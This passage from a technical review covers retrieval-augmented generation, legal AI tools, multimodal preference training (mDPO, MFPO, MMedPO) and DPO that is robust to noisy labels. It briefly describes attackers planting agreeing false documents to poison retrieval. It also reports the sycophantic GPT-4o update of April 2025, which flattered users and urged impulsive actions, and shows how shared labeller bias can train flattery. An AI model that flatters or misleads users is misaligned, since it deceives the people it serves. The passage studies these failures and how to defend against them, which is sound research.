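Astute RAG would group the memory passage with the old page and put the current page in a separate group. The outdated answer would then have two sources, one from memory and one external, while the correct answer would have only one.

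Suppose that each source is right 80% of the time and that only these two answers are possible, both equally likely at the start. Each source then multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The table shows how the result changes as the calculation takes more into account.

| What the calculation takes into account | Odds, age four : 18 months | Probability of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 16 : 4 | 20% |
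| Memory and the old page count as one source | 4 : 4 | 50% |
| Both describe the schedule before 2026 | 1 : 4 | 80% |
| The current page is from the authority, and 99% reliable | 1 : 99 | 99% |

The model probably learned the schedule from pages like the parenting site's, so counting both the model's answer and the page partly counts the same evidence twice. The page's date matters even more, because an accurate page from 2021 would give age four whether or not the schedule changed in 2026. The page is therefore no evidence against the change.

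Astute RAG has the model judge "credibility and agreement" instead of doing this arithmetic, and a capable model may well prefer a health authority to a parenting site. But the prompts label passages only as memory or external, without a publisher or a date. Taking one paragraph from each website can also leave out a date at the top of the page.

A system could attach the publisher, country and date to each passage, though these can mislead too. A blog post from last week may repeat the 2021 schedule, and another country's health authority may publish an official, current schedule that is wrong for this child. The model needs the date a rule takes effect and the place where it applies. If the hospital already has the current schedule for its own country, it's simpler to make the model follow that document and ignore its memory.

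Checking the intermediate steps might not reveal the mistake. Another model rated 98.2% of Astute RAG's groupings and 95.0% of its confidence scores as correct. But it checked only whether the groups matched the passages and whether the confidence matched the groups, so high confidence in age four could pass.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness by planting documents. Anyone who can publish web pages or edit a shared collection can add false passages on a subject, and several that agree will look like confirmation. A model's memory offers some protection on well-known subjects but little on recent or obscure ones. RobustRAG, another method in the comparison, extracts an answer from each passage separately before combining them. This limits the influence of one bad passage but works less well when most passages are bad. RobustRAG can also do worse on ordinary searches. With Gemini, it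 often refused to answer and scored 45.6%, eight points below ordinary retrieval.

The RGB passages were unhelpful, but nobody wrote them to deceive the model, so that test doesn't measure how well Astute RAG resists deliberately planted passages. Restricting the search to a vetted collection would keep most outsiders from adding documents, but the collection could still contain outdated ones.

### Legal research tools

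American lawyers have used vetted collections for decades, mostly from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Both companies now sell AI tools that search their databases and answer from the results. In early 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of claim with 202 questions in spring 2024. Some came from bar exam preparation, and others asked about recent changes in the law or contained a false premise. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and incomplete if it refused the question or gave no sources for its main claims.

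The table's first three columns are percentages of all answers. The last three show how often the researchers identified each cause, as a percentage of the tool's hallucinated answers. An answer could have more than one cause.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor retrieval | Inapplicable authority | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 47 | 38 | 28 |
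| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 20 | 23 | 61 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 49 |

GPT-4 without documents hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools hallucinated less often, but none came near zero. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error.

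When retrieval was poor, the tool had often matched similar words with different meanings. Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, using a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case with a party named William Luther.

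"Inapplicable authority" covers sources from the wrong court or place, and those that a later decision has overruled. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as current law while citing the case that had overturned it. Ask Practical Law AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as still in force, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022 and all three articles the tool cited discussed the reversal. This resembles the vaccine example, except that the new document was already in the prompt. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training data over the retrieved text when it has seen far more writing about one rule than the other, though they couldn't observe this inside these products.

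Westlaw flags cases that are no longer good law, but its AI tool sometimes repeated a claim from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first and then suppressed citations to flagged cases. If so, the lawyer would still read the outdated claim but lose the easiest way to check it. It would be better to filter out flagged cases before the model writes, or to give the model the warning along with the case.

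LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study because it had tested Ask Practical Law AI on work meant for AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. When it agreed and the researchers ran the same questions, AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis said in a statement published by Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate than the study found. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the study's percentages don't estimate how often lawyers get a wrong answer in everyday use.

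The products have changed since 2024, and later tests used different questions. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked the tools to survey unemployment insurance law across US states. Westlaw's AI was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, both less accurate than a standard retrieval system.

Vals AI's July 2025 comparison, *VLAIR*, found higher accuracy, about 80% for both ChatGPT and three smaller legal products. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part, and at least one of the companies that did is a Vals AI customer. The legal products generally cited better sources than ChatGPT, except on questions that needed the latest information. ChatGPT could search the open web for these, while the legal products often searched only their own databases, which keep out bad pages but may also lack the newest good ones.

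Quotations from real sources can also be false. In April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations from genuine cases in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a general retrieval tool, using a small collection of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of its outputs, including wrong references and poor handling of legal context.

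### When the picture and the name give different answers

A multimodal model can contradict itself even without retrieved documents. Developers usually train its image encoder and language model separately, on different data, before connecting them. In *Unraveling Cross-Modality Knowledge Conflicts in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model gives the same answer about a subject when it sees a picture of it and when it reads its name.

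1. Show the model a picture, for example of the Sydney Opera House, and check that it can name the subject.
2. Ask a question about the subject, with the picture and four possible answers.
3. Ask again without the picture, adding a sentence that gives the subject's name.
4. Count how often the two answers differ.

Some answers differ only because the model is worse at using pictures. To allow for this, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the difference in accuracy:

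conflict rate ≥ share of differing answers − (accuracy with name − accuracy with picture)

For LLaVA-34b, the largest of the five models, this gives 24.90 − (82.32 − 77.95) = 20.53% on ViQuAE, a set of questions about well-known people, places and things. The other models had rates of up to 28.1% on ViQuAE. Zhu and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, but their second dataset, InfoSeek, supports this less well, because the rate fell from 42.9% for the smallest LLaVA model to 28.6% for the largest. The smallest model's accuracy with pictures was 27%, barely better than guessing among four options, so many of its "conflicts" may be guesses.

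Choosing the more confident answer doesn't work. With the smallest LLaVA model it gave 60.1% accuracy on ViQuAE, compared with 78.4% for always using the name. Zhu and colleagues instead proposed dynamic contrastive decoding, which subtracts one set of predictions from the other:

score(option) = c₁ × log p₁(option) − c₂ × log p₂(option)

Here p₁ is the probability from the more confident version of the question (picture or name), and p₂ is the probability from the less confident one. The weights c₁ and c₂ are the highest probability each version gives to any option. In this invented example, the name version is more confident, so c₁ is 0.48 and c₂ is 0.40.

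| Option | Probability with name | Probability with picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.40 | −0.98 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.90 |

The name alone would give A and the picture alone would give C, but the method chooses B. It treats the options favoured by the less confident version as likely errors and lowers their scores. Here A loses its small lead because the picture also gave it some support. It is strange to penalise an option for having support from both sources, and the method goes wrong whenever the less confident version is right.

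Accuracy rose by only 0 to 2.4 points compared with using the name alone. The main reported result is an average gain of 2.24 points for LLaVA-34b, from 2.36 on ViQuAE and 2.12 on InfoSeek. But the paper gives two starting scores for that model on ViQuAE, 80.99% and 82.46%, and with the higher one the gain there is only 0.89 points.

Zhu and colleagues also tried showing the model both of its answers and asking which was correct, a method that works when the model's probabilities aren't available. On ViQuAE, this method raised LLaVA-34b's accuracy from 69.1% with the picture alone to 73.6%, still well below its accuracy with the name alone.

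Both methods need a name that can replace the picture, and in these experiments the dataset supplied the correct one. The name on a medicine packet could replace a photograph of it if the model read the label correctly. A chest X-ray has no such name, and only a description of the findings the doctor is asking about could replace it.

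## mDPO: training on preferences without ignoring the image

In *MDPO*, Wang and colleagues found that images can contribute almost nothing to preference training. We might expect this training to make a model rely more on the picture, since labellers can favour the answers that describe it correctly.

The mDPO paper compares two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open multimodal model. Both were trained with standard DPO on the same 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, one with the images and one without. Both copies then answered the 96 questions of MMHalBench, this time with the images. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6, and any answer below 3 counts as hallucinated. The copy trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

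Wang and colleagues call this the unconditional preference problem. The model learns which answers labellers prefer, but not that the preference depends on what the image shows. Bunny may still have used the images when answering, since it had learned to do so before either round of preference training. Ordinary DPO had also barely helped, raising the average score from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowering the hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two answers. There was therefore little improvement that the images could have accounted for.

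Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, found a similar sign that a model was neglecting the image. They trained the model on preference pairs that differed only in their text, then tested it on 100 images with and without heavy noise. Its performance differed by only 9%. This result describes the model only after training, so on its own it can't show that preference training caused the neglect.

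### How the loss can fall without the image

Here m is the image, q is the question, y is an answer and r(m, q, y) is the answer's implicit reward, which is β times its log-ratio. DPO trains the model to increase the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, but it does not require that difference to depend on m. In the earlier example of the healthy lungs, the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.371 as the model came to favour "no pneumonia". It would have fallen just as far if the model had learned to deny pneumonia whatever the X-ray showed.

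Some preference pairs make it very easy for a model to ignore the image. *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rejected answer that places a gallstone in the lung. A model can learn to avoid that answer without using the scan.

Better data could prevent a model from lowering its loss while ignoring the image. The data could include a second pair with the same question and the same two answers, but an X-ray that does show pneumonia, so the labels are reversed. A model that ignores the image gets the same difference for this pair with the opposite sign. Its losses on the two pairs are 0.371 and 1.171, an average of 0.771, which is worse than the 0.693 it had before training. Ordinary preference datasets generally don't contain such pairs.

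### Three terms instead of one

Wang and colleagues kept the existing pairs and changed the loss. With y_w for the chosen answer, y_l for the rejected one and m′ for a damaged copy of the image, mDPO adds up three terms:

- Ordinary DPO: −log σ(r(m, q, y_w) − r(m, q, y_l))
- Conditional term: −log σ(r(m, q, y_w) − r(m′, q, y_w))
- Anchor: −log σ(r(m, q, y_w) − δ), with δ set to 0

The conditional term has the same answer on both sides and only the image differs, so the wording can't indicate which side should be preferred. The table shows three invented cases with β = 0.1. The first four numeric columns are log-probabilities of the chosen answer.

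| Case | Reference, full image | Reference, damaged image | Trained, full image | Trained, damaged image | Conditional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models ignore the image | −42 | −42 | −40 | −40 | 0.693 |
| Only the trained model ignores it | −42 | −50 | −40 | −40 | 1.171 |
| The trained model depends on it more | −42 | −50 | −40 | −56 | 0.371 |

When the trained model and the reference model both ignore the image, the two rewards are equal and the loss stays at log 2 (0.693), however much the trained model favours the chosen wording. If training makes the model ignore an image that the reference model used, the loss rises. The loss falls only when the answer depends more on the full image than it did at the start.

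Wang and colleagues make m′ by randomly cropping "less than 20%" of the original image. This could mean that they remove that much or keep only that much. Their analysis suggests the second reading, because they say the cropped image "contains insufficient visual information", which would hardly be true with four fifths of the image intact. But they also describe images with "parts erased", which leaves some doubt.

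The results depend on how the image is damaged. With the small crop, 27.0% of Bunny's image descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there. The figure was 33.7% with crops of 20% to 50% and 40.7% with an unrelated image. Wang and colleagues think that unrelated images are too easy to identify. In medical use, a random crop may happen to contain the nodule that the answer describes, and the term then trains the model to assign a lower probability to a correct answer.

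There is also a theoretical objection to mDPO's conditional term, set out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025). In the derivation of DPO, the quantity Z cancels because both answers follow the same prompt. In the conditional term, the prompts contain different images, so an extra β log(Z(m,q)/Z(m′,q)) should remain, but mDPO leaves it out. This missing quantity is an unknown offset that varies from example to example, so without it the conditional term no longer follows from the Bradley-Terry model. The term could still be a useful training signal, but that has to be tested by experiment.

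### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The anchor deals with a weakness already mentioned, that the DPO loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer drops from −42 to −45 and that of the rejected one from −40 to −51. The log-ratios are −3 and −11, so the difference is still 8. The DPO loss is therefore 0.371, the same as when the chosen answer became more probable, even though the model is now only about one twentieth as likely to give that answer as it was before.

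*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. In its smallest experiments, which train on one prompt with one-token answers, probability sometimes moved to tokens that mean the opposite of the preferred one. This happened when the chosen and rejected answers were similar in meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected answers became much less likely on test data as well. Pairs written to reduce hallucination may be especially prone to displacement, since the two answers often differ in a single detail.

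With δ at 0, the anchor's loss is 0.598 when the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2 and 0.854 when it is −3, so the anchor distinguishes the two cases that DPO treats as equal. The anchor pushes the chosen answer's reward above zero but doesn't guarantee that the reward stays there.

The two terms improved results more together than separately. Adding only the anchor to plain DPO raised Bunny's MMHalBench score by 0.08, and adding only the conditional term raised it by 0.22, but adding both raised it by 0.68. One likely reason is that the conditional loss, like DPO's, depends on a difference between likelihoods. Without the anchor, the model can lower this loss by making the answer less likely with both images, as long as the likelihood drops further with the damaged one.

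### Results against ordinary DPO

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the same 10,000 pairs. They tested the models on MMHalBench and on two benchmarks for image description. Object HalBench has 300 cases, and its response-level CHAIR score is the percentage of responses that mention an object not in the image. AMBER has about 1,000 images with lists of the objects in them, so it can also measure coverage, the percentage of those objects that a description mentions.

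| Model | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench CHAIR, responses (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before | 2.11 | 0.58 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA, before | 2.19 | 0.57 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 0.65 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 0.54 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

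DPO made LLaVA hallucinate more on MMHalBench than it had before training, while mDPO made it hallucinate slightly less. The improvement for Bunny was much larger. Bunny's results with mDPO also got better as Wang and colleagues added more preference pairs, which didn't happen with plain DPO.

Domain experts compared Bunny's answers to MMHalBench questions after training with DPO and with mDPO. They judged the mDPO answer better or equally good on 89% of questions and the DPO answer better on 11%.

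The gains on MMHalBench were uneven. The test weights eight types of question equally, and about half of Bunny's improvement over DPO came from one type, questions with a false premise, such as what colour a hat is when nobody in the picture wears one. Bunny's average on these rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. On questions about object attributes, it scored 3.08 with mDPO, below both DPO (3.25) and the untrained model (3.92). Each type has only a dozen questions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that mDPO mainly taught Bunny to contradict misleading questions.

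### Fewer errors or fewer statements

A model can also avoid errors by mentioning less, and Bunny's coverage was 6.7 points lower with mDPO than with DPO. Wang and colleagues call the loss minor given the improvement elsewhere.

AMBER's figures allow a rough check. Its own CHAIR score is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture. Bunny with mDPO scores 4.9% and mentions 67.4 of every 100 objects that are in the picture. For every 100 objects in the picture, it therefore also mentions about 67.4 × 0.049/0.951, or 3.5, that aren't. The table below shows the same calculation for the other versions.

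| Model | Real objects mentioned, per 100 present | Invented objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before | 75.6 | 8.2 |
| Bunny, DPO | 74.1 | 6.4 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 67.4 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA, before | 51.8 | 4.1 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 55.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 52.4 | 2.4 |

Compared with DPO, mDPO removed about three invented objects from Bunny's descriptions, but also nearly seven real ones. Describing less of the image probably explains a good part of Bunny's lower error rate. It can't explain LLaVA's improvement over the untrained model, because LLaVA invented fewer objects and mentioned slightly more real ones.

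How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on the use. When a model describes a holiday photo, leaving out a chair matters less than inventing a dog. But in a radiology report, an omitted fracture can do as much harm as an invented one, so a hallucination rate without a measure of omissions is little use for choosing a medical model.

Later methods have the same difficulty. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, adjust DPO word by word. They compare the model's predictions for a clear and a blurred image to find words in the chosen answer that should depend on the image but that the model mostly guesses, and give those words more weight. They also soften the penalty on some words in the rejected answer, since even a bad answer gets some visible details right.

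For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a more recent model than Bunny, the share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object fell from 43.2% to 30.6% with DPO and to 16.7% with this method. But accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions also fell, from 90.0% before training to 86.2% with DPO and 85.1% with this method. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model had become cautious and answered "yes" less often. They don't report coverage, so their results don't show how many real objects the descriptions lost.

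*DA-DPO* (2026) also finds that preference training reduces hallucination but somewhat weakens general ability. It accounts for the difficulty of each preference pair, which reduces this loss on most tests.

### Damaging the part that matters

A random crop removes whatever happens to lie outside it. Jiang and colleagues designed Modality-Fair Preference Optimization (MFPO) to damage only what the answer is about:

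1. Rank the words in the preference data and keep the most important ones.
2. Use a segmentation model, which outlines objects in pictures, to find the matching regions.
3. Add noise to those regions and leave the rest of the image alone.
4. Train with a text term, an image term and a margin term that discourages the reward of the chosen answer from falling, much as in mDPO.
5. Start with pairs on which the model is confident and move on to harder ones.

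In a manual check of 100 examples, 86% of the keywords named important objects. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the response-level CHAIR score on Object HalBench was 21.7 with noise over the whole image, 16.5 with noise on a random fifth of it, and 13.4 with noise on the chosen regions. Coverage on AMBER rose from 51.0% to 55.7%, so this model made fewer errors without describing less of the image. But on the newer LLaVA-v1.6, coverage fell by 2.9 points.

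Jiang and colleagues also trained mDPO on their own preference data, where it scored 29.3 against MFPO's 13.4. MFPO still scored 21.9 without its image term, so almost half of its advantage over mDPO came from something else, perhaps the ordering from easy to hard or other training settings.

In medicine, the relevant region is often a lesion. MMedPO (Multimodal Medical Preference Optimization) uses a medical vision tool to find it and adds noise there. The correct answer with the clean scan is the preferred example, and the same answer with the noisy scan is the rejected one. Other pairs use the clean scan for both examples and contrast the correct answer with a plausible false one, written by the model itself or by GPT-4o.

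Zhu and colleagues also weight each pair by a clinical relevance score. For false answers, several medical language models discuss the score until they agree. For noisy scans, the score is the vision tool's confidence that it has found the lesion. Low-scoring pairs influence training less, which limits the harm when the tool adds noise to the wrong place.

MMedPO raised the accuracy of LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical version of LLaVA, from 61.3% to 73.1% on fixed-answer questions about scans from the SLAKE dataset, compared with 62.0% for DPO. In writing chest X-ray reports, it raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a radiologist's report, from 14.6 to 23.5. But ordinary fine-tuning on example reports reached 22.8 by itself, and adding MMedPO raised that only to 24.0. Word overlap is also a poor guide to clinical accuracy, since "no fracture" and "fracture" differ by only one word.

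Adding noise to the lesion worked only slightly better than adding it to the whole scan, by 0.1 to 1 point on the four datasets. Jiang and colleagues found a much larger difference for everyday photographs. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare their method with mDPO, so it isn't clear how much a medical model gains from the extra components.

### Comparisons on newer models

Researchers with competing methods have since tested mDPO on newer models, and their results disagree. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, found mDPO worse than plain DPO. On MMHalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated in 18.1% of answers before training, 11.5% after DPO and 14.9% after mDPO. DPO improved that model by an average of 3.9% over five benchmarks, while mDPO made it 1.2% worse. DPO also beat mDPO on the 3B version and on LLaVA-1.5.

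The comparison may be unfair to mDPO. Li and colleagues kept its original β of 0.1, although their own method worked better with values around 0.5. They also describe mDPO's rejected image as one made with diffusion noise, whereas Wang and colleagues got their best results with a cropped image.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, compared mDPO with DPO by training two 7B models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision, each on two datasets. Across five benchmarks, mDPO beat DPO by 0.2 to 1.6 points. They found neither the large gains that Wang and colleagues reported for Bunny nor the losses that Li and colleagues found.

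Deng and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the missing Z by training on image pairs alone and on answer pairs alone. Training on image pairs did worse by 2.0 points on one dataset and 0.6 on the other. This comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the model also learns different things from the two kinds of pair.

Their own method avoids the problem by putting both images into one prompt and adding an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The prompt is then the same for both answers, so Z cancels again. An image editor makes the second image by changing one detail of the original, and another model changes the same detail in the answer. Each answer is right for one image and wrong for the other. A model can't get these mirrored pairs right while ignoring the image, and because the images are nearly identical, it can't rely on an obvious difference in style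 either.

This method had the best overall score on both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.2 points. On AMBER's questions about relations between objects, it did worse than plain DPO on both models and both sets of data, and so did mDPO, by 1.6 to 8.1 points. Deng and colleagues suspect that the data partly explain their own method's result, since only 828 of their 19,453 edited pairs change a relation. Many medical findings depend on relations, such as whether the tip of a feeding tube lies in the stomach or in the airway.

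## Wrong and biased preference data: robust DPO and the GPT-4o rollback

mDPO and its successors change what a model learns from a preference pair, but like ordinary DPO they still assume that the label is correct.

Some labelling errors are random, such as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button, and in a large dataset the correct labels outweigh them. Other errors are systematic. If most labellers choose whichever answer sounds more confident, collecting more labels from them only reinforces the mistake in the model. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% of preference labels to be wrong or ambiguous, whether people or language models had supplied them. That figure doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones.

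### Correcting for random flips

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that every label has the same probability e, below one half, of being flipped. L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as recorded, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss with the two answers swapped. Their corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

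On average, this loss equals the DPO loss with clean labels. To show why, we write A for the loss when the label is right and B for the loss when it is flipped.

- With probability 1 − e the label is right, and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)A − eB] / (1 − 2e).
- With probability e the label is flipped, so A and B change places and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)B − eA] / (1 − 2e).

Multiplying each by its probability and adding them gives

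[(1 − e)²A − e(1 − e)B + e(1 − e)B − e²A] / (1 − 2e)

The two terms in B cancel, leaving A × [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, the average is exactly A.

An older remedy, label smoothing or conservative DPO, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it: (1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) + e × L(rejected, chosen). The table compares the losses for a flip rate of 0.2 and a model that favours the better answer by a scaled margin of 2. (The scaled margin is β times the difference between the log-ratios.)

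| Loss | Label right (80%) | Label flipped (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 |
| Label smoothing | 0.527 | 1.727 | 0.767 |
| Corrected loss | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.127 |

Only the corrected loss averages 0.127, the value for clean labels. The negative entry is harmless because training depends on how the loss changes, not on its sign.

For a single pair, smoothing stops increasing the margin once the model assigns the label a probability of 80%, at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. Ordinary DPO has no such limit, so it can keep training the model to fit a flipped label more confidently. Smoothing limits that damage, but it also limits what the model learns from correct labels, and over many similar pairs it lowers a margin that the flipped labels already limit. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, ordinary DPO reaches an average margin of 1.39, and smoothing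 lowers this to about 0.75.

### What the correction costs

The corrected loss equals the ordinary loss minus e/(1 − 2e) times the scaled margin, or a third of the scaled margin at a flip rate of 0.2. A larger margin therefore always lowers the loss, even on a flipped pair, where a larger margin is a bigger mistake. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the model further in the wrong direction on these pairs than DPO does. The method relies on the correct pairs to outweigh them.

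The losses in the table show that the correction increases variance. The right and flipped labels give losses 2 apart with ordinary DPO and 3.33 apart with the correction, so the model needs more data to average out the differences. For a simplified class of models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that training with the correction takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

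The proof also assumes that developers know e. If they set it to 0.2 when the true rate is 0.1, the average loss is the clean loss minus a sixth of the margin, and the model can keep lowering it by moving further from the reference model. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues try several values of e and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs. The held-out labels contain errors too, but random errors lower every version's expected accuracy without changing which is highest.

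### Tests on text models

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small text model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality and then flipped 40% of the labels at random, so the test matched their assumptions exactly. After 1,000 training steps, the corrected loss gave an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and DPO with smoothing reached 0.83.

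The gains were smaller on real conversations, where the error rate was unknown and a setting of 0.1 worked best. Llama 2 7B's win rate improved over the starting model by 51.2% with the corrected loss, 45.8% with ordinary DPO and 39.2% with smoothing.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also reports disappointing results for smoothing. In 18 of the 21 combinations of three text models and seven benchmarks, smoothing lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won.

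Developers can select the corrected loss in TRL, an open-source training library. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this loss when the noise rate is known, and otherwise suggests IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared one. But IPO scored 0.82 in the film review test, below ordinary DPO. The guide also suggests discarding pairs on which fewer than 70% of labellers agree, which removes many careless errors but keeps any mistake that most labellers share.

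Other methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates its confidence that each label is correct. In one example from a real dataset, the prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The "chosen" answer began with the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. RE-PO gave this label a confidence of about 0.037, so it had little influence on training.

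Cho and colleagues' method treats each label as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied. It starts with ordinary DPO, then checks the model's margin on each pair. If the margin strongly contradicts the label, the method trains the model partly in the opposite direction. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method's average win rate against ordinary DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

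### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

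OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

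Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users rewarded flattery during training, they would probably reward it in the test too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

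The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday evening, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that users come to regret, but it would do less for users who remain happy with a wrong answer.

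OpenAI didn't say it would stop using thumbs data. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Why the flip correction makes a shared bias worse

In a hypothetical dataset, one in ten pairs contrasts an accurate answer with one that agrees with the user's mistaken belief. Labellers choose the answer that agrees with the user in 70% of these pairs and make random errors in 10% of the others, so 16% of all labels are wrong. The example assumes that the developers know this figure exactly.

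The table shows what a model would learn about the agreeable answers, given enough data to match the averages.

| Training loss | Implied probability that the agreeable answer is better |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 70% |
| Label smoothing, e = 0.16 | 64% |
| Corrected loss, e = 0.16 | 79% |

The right figure would be close to zero, but the correction raises 70% to (0.70 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.32), or 79%, because it assumes that the majority view is correct and that random flips have diluted it. Smoothing lowers the figure but can't bring it below 50%.

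The algebra would work if the developers could identify the affected pairs and set e to 0.7 only for those. To do that, they would need to know the accurate answer for at least a sample of such pairs, and they could then fix the labels instead. Held-out pairs from the same labellers wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that had learned to flatter would score well on them.

Methods that detect suspicious labels could also fail here. Cho and colleagues' method starts with ordinary DPO, so in this example the model would first learn to prefer the agreeable answers. The 30% of labels that favour accuracy would then contradict the model's margin, and the method might treat them as flipped. The method was stable in their tests for this kind of self-confirmation, but a bias shared by most labellers is a harder case than randomly flipped labels.

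Some methods target consistent errors. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) addresses biases tied to content, such as a preference for long answers, and reports that its method has the largest advantage when there are many such errors. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the model to match the scores of a separate reward model. This method did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. Developers can also collect separate labels for qualities that people tend to confuse, such as helpfulness and safety.

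### Labels that AI systems produce

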